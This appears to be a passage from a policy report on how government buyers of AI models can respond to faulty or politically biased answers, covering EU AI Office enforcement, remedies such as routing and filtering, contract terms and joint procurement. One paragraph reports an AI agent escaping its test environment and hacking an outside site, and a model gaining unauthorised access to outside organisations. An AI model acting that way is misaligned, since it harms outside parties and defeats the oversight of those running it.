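The European Commission says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers in reserve, but it has begun to use those powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

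The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the download site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office wrote to the companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has not announced a recall or a fine under these powers.

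The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The Commission would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, though it could make doing business in Europe harder for the company.

A recall would not stop a ministry from running weights it has already downloaded. A ministry that tunes its copy does not normally take over the original developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating whoever modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The SEA-LION model based on Llama used a little over 1 per cent of Llama's.

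Many faults that a ministry finds would also fall outside these powers. The systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for developers include major accidents, loss of control and help with making biological weapons. A model that denies the camps in Xinjiang would not obviously break a rule about any of these. The AI Office is also understaffed. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

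### Five remedies a buyer controls

Suppose a ministry's AI assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, of which 100 concern politically sensitive facts, and it gets 60 of those wrong. The table compares some ways the ministry could respond, using invented but plausible error rates.

| Response | Wrong answers left | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a model that gets 10% of sensitive questions wrong | 10 | New contract and new tests |
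| Tell staff not to ask such questions, and 80% comply | 12 | 80 questions need another source |
| Send sensitive questions to the better model, with a router that recognises 90% of them | 15 | 198 ordinary questions also go to the second model |
| Filter answers, catching 80% of the wrong ones | 12 | The filter blocks 199 good answers |

The router and the filter each misclassify 2 per cent of harmless material. Because almost all of the ministry's questions are harmless, only 48 of the 247 answers that the filter blocks are wrong.

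**Replacing the model** works best if a substitute is ready, as when the French Treasury replaced Qwen with Mistral in a day. Whether to pay for a substitute in advance depends on the same calculation as for any fallback. Chatham House advises governments to reserve money for a switch, negotiate with alternative suppliers beforehand and require systems to work with several models. Otherwise a ministry can gradually become locked in as its software, data formats and staff skills adapt to one supplier.

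**Restricting the model to certain tasks** costs almost nothing. A technical limit is more reliable than an instruction to staff, so a ministry that trusts a model only with code could offer it only inside a programming tool. The restriction fails when a permitted task includes a sensitive subject, as when CrowdStrike mentioned Tibet in a coding request.

**Routing** keeps the cheaper or more capable model for most work and sends the remaining questions to a second model. The ministry has to maintain both models and a classifier that checks attached documents as well as the question. The second model also has to answer the questions it receives well in the user's language. Mistral Medium, for example, would be a poor choice for questions in Chinese about Xinjiang.

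**Filtering** adds the cost of running a second model on every answer. It also makes users wait, because the filter has to process the whole answer before approving it. A filter can block a false statement but can't correct it, and it will often miss a summary that leaves out an important accusation. Adding a filter to a router helps less than the table would lead readers to expect if both rely on the same words.

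**Retuning** is the only remedy of these that changes the model. The ministry needs the weights, or a supplier that offers tuning as a service. The computing can be cheap, but the ministry also has to write good examples, check for the uneven results and weaker safeguards that tuning can cause, and repeat the work for each new version.

### What to put in the contract

A contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed version available, announce changes, and let the buyer test the new version and end the contract if it fails. The EU's model contractual clauses include a right to audit. A buyer can add a list of test questions and a maximum failure rate so both sides know what counts as a breach.

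The notice period has to be long enough for a ministry to test the new version and, if it fails, move to another supplier. If testing takes two weeks and moving takes six, the ministry needs at least eight weeks' notice. With only two, it would discover the fault on the day the new version replaced the old one.

Small buyers will find such terms hard to get, and a reseller can promise only what the developer has promised it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that standard API contracts and subscriptions give customers few enforceable rights because AI companies are still experimenting with their prices and products. Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with developers, covering both the state's own use and the conditions for private companies. A government negotiating on behalf of a whole country would have more bargaining power than a single ministry.

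### When developers have given way

Developers have sometimes changed a service after a foreign government complained. In February 2024, an Indian minister said that an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation. Grok's owners then restricted the feature, partly by blocking it in countries where such images are illegal.

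Neither company announced that it had retrained its model, and filters or settings could explain both changes. A government can therefore get a developer to change what a hosted service does in its country, but evidence that a government has made a foreign developer retrain a model is much harder to find.

The governments in these cases acted as regulators rather than customers, and they could block or punish a service. Regulatory pressure can protect the public, as when it stops people from making abusive images, but pressure to change an answer about a prime minister may mainly protect that politician.

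### Would buying together help?

Chatham House recommends that middle powers harmonise their procurement standards and bargain collectively with AI companies. It expects this to work best among countries that face common threats, trust each other and can hold members to an agreement. Small regional groups may therefore manage it more easily than large, diverse ones.

Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their purchasing in certain categories and open the tenders to each other's suppliers. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, about 13.6 per cent of the EU's economic output. But very little of that is spent on AI models, and the proposal concentrates on robotics, telecommunications and critical infrastructure. It would do more to create customers for new suppliers than to put pressure on the makers of today's chatbots.

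World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though they allow exceptions for security. Brookings also expects the United States to react, perhaps by attaching conditions to exports of advanced chips.

A joint purchase may be worth little to a developer, and in theory the EU has far more power as a regulator than as a customer. The Commission's cloud tender is worth at most €30 million a year. Christoph calculates that a 3 per cent fine on Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion, which is 300 times as much.

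Leicht doubts that it could use this power, arguing in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a developer facing a burdensome demand can ask the US government for help and that European governments fear retaliation. Leicht also argues that foreign rules worked best when technology policy attracted little political attention, and that AI now attracts a great deal.

Since that article appeared, the AI Office has shown that it will demand information from the biggest American developers. It has not yet publicly forced one to make an expensive change, which is the kind of enforcement Leicht considers unrealistic. If it did and Washington accepted the decision, Leicht's argument would look much weaker.

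Researchers also disagree about whether EU rules would affect the models that other countries buy. Schwab and colleagues describe the view that developers can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more documents. The opposing view is that the EU's code requires safety measures in the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. If the opposing view is right, a ministry in Kenya would benefit from European enforcement without having any say in it.

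Leicht's doubts are mainly about attempts to control how developers build their models. They apply much less to contract terms such as a fixed model version or notice of changes, which don't require a developer to change its training. Leicht supports joint negotiations over access, and so disagrees little with Chatham House on this point.

Some proposals go beyond contract terms. Forethought suggests that middle powers use their economic and military leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. They would then have to verify that it would refuse, which would be extremely difficult with today's methods for finding hidden behaviour. In an interview that Reed summarises, Leicht argues that allied democracies should build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. That would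 give them control over the training, but it would not help a ministry whose current assistant has just failed a test.

Shared evaluation is cheaper and needs less political agreement. Peru and Chile could write one set of questions in Spanish, test the same models, publish the results and still buy separately. They could also send evidence of serious risks to the EU's AI Office, which has powers they lack. The office would not have to act on it. Schwab and colleagues also cite a warning that in such partnerships the side with more resources tends to set the agenda and the methods.
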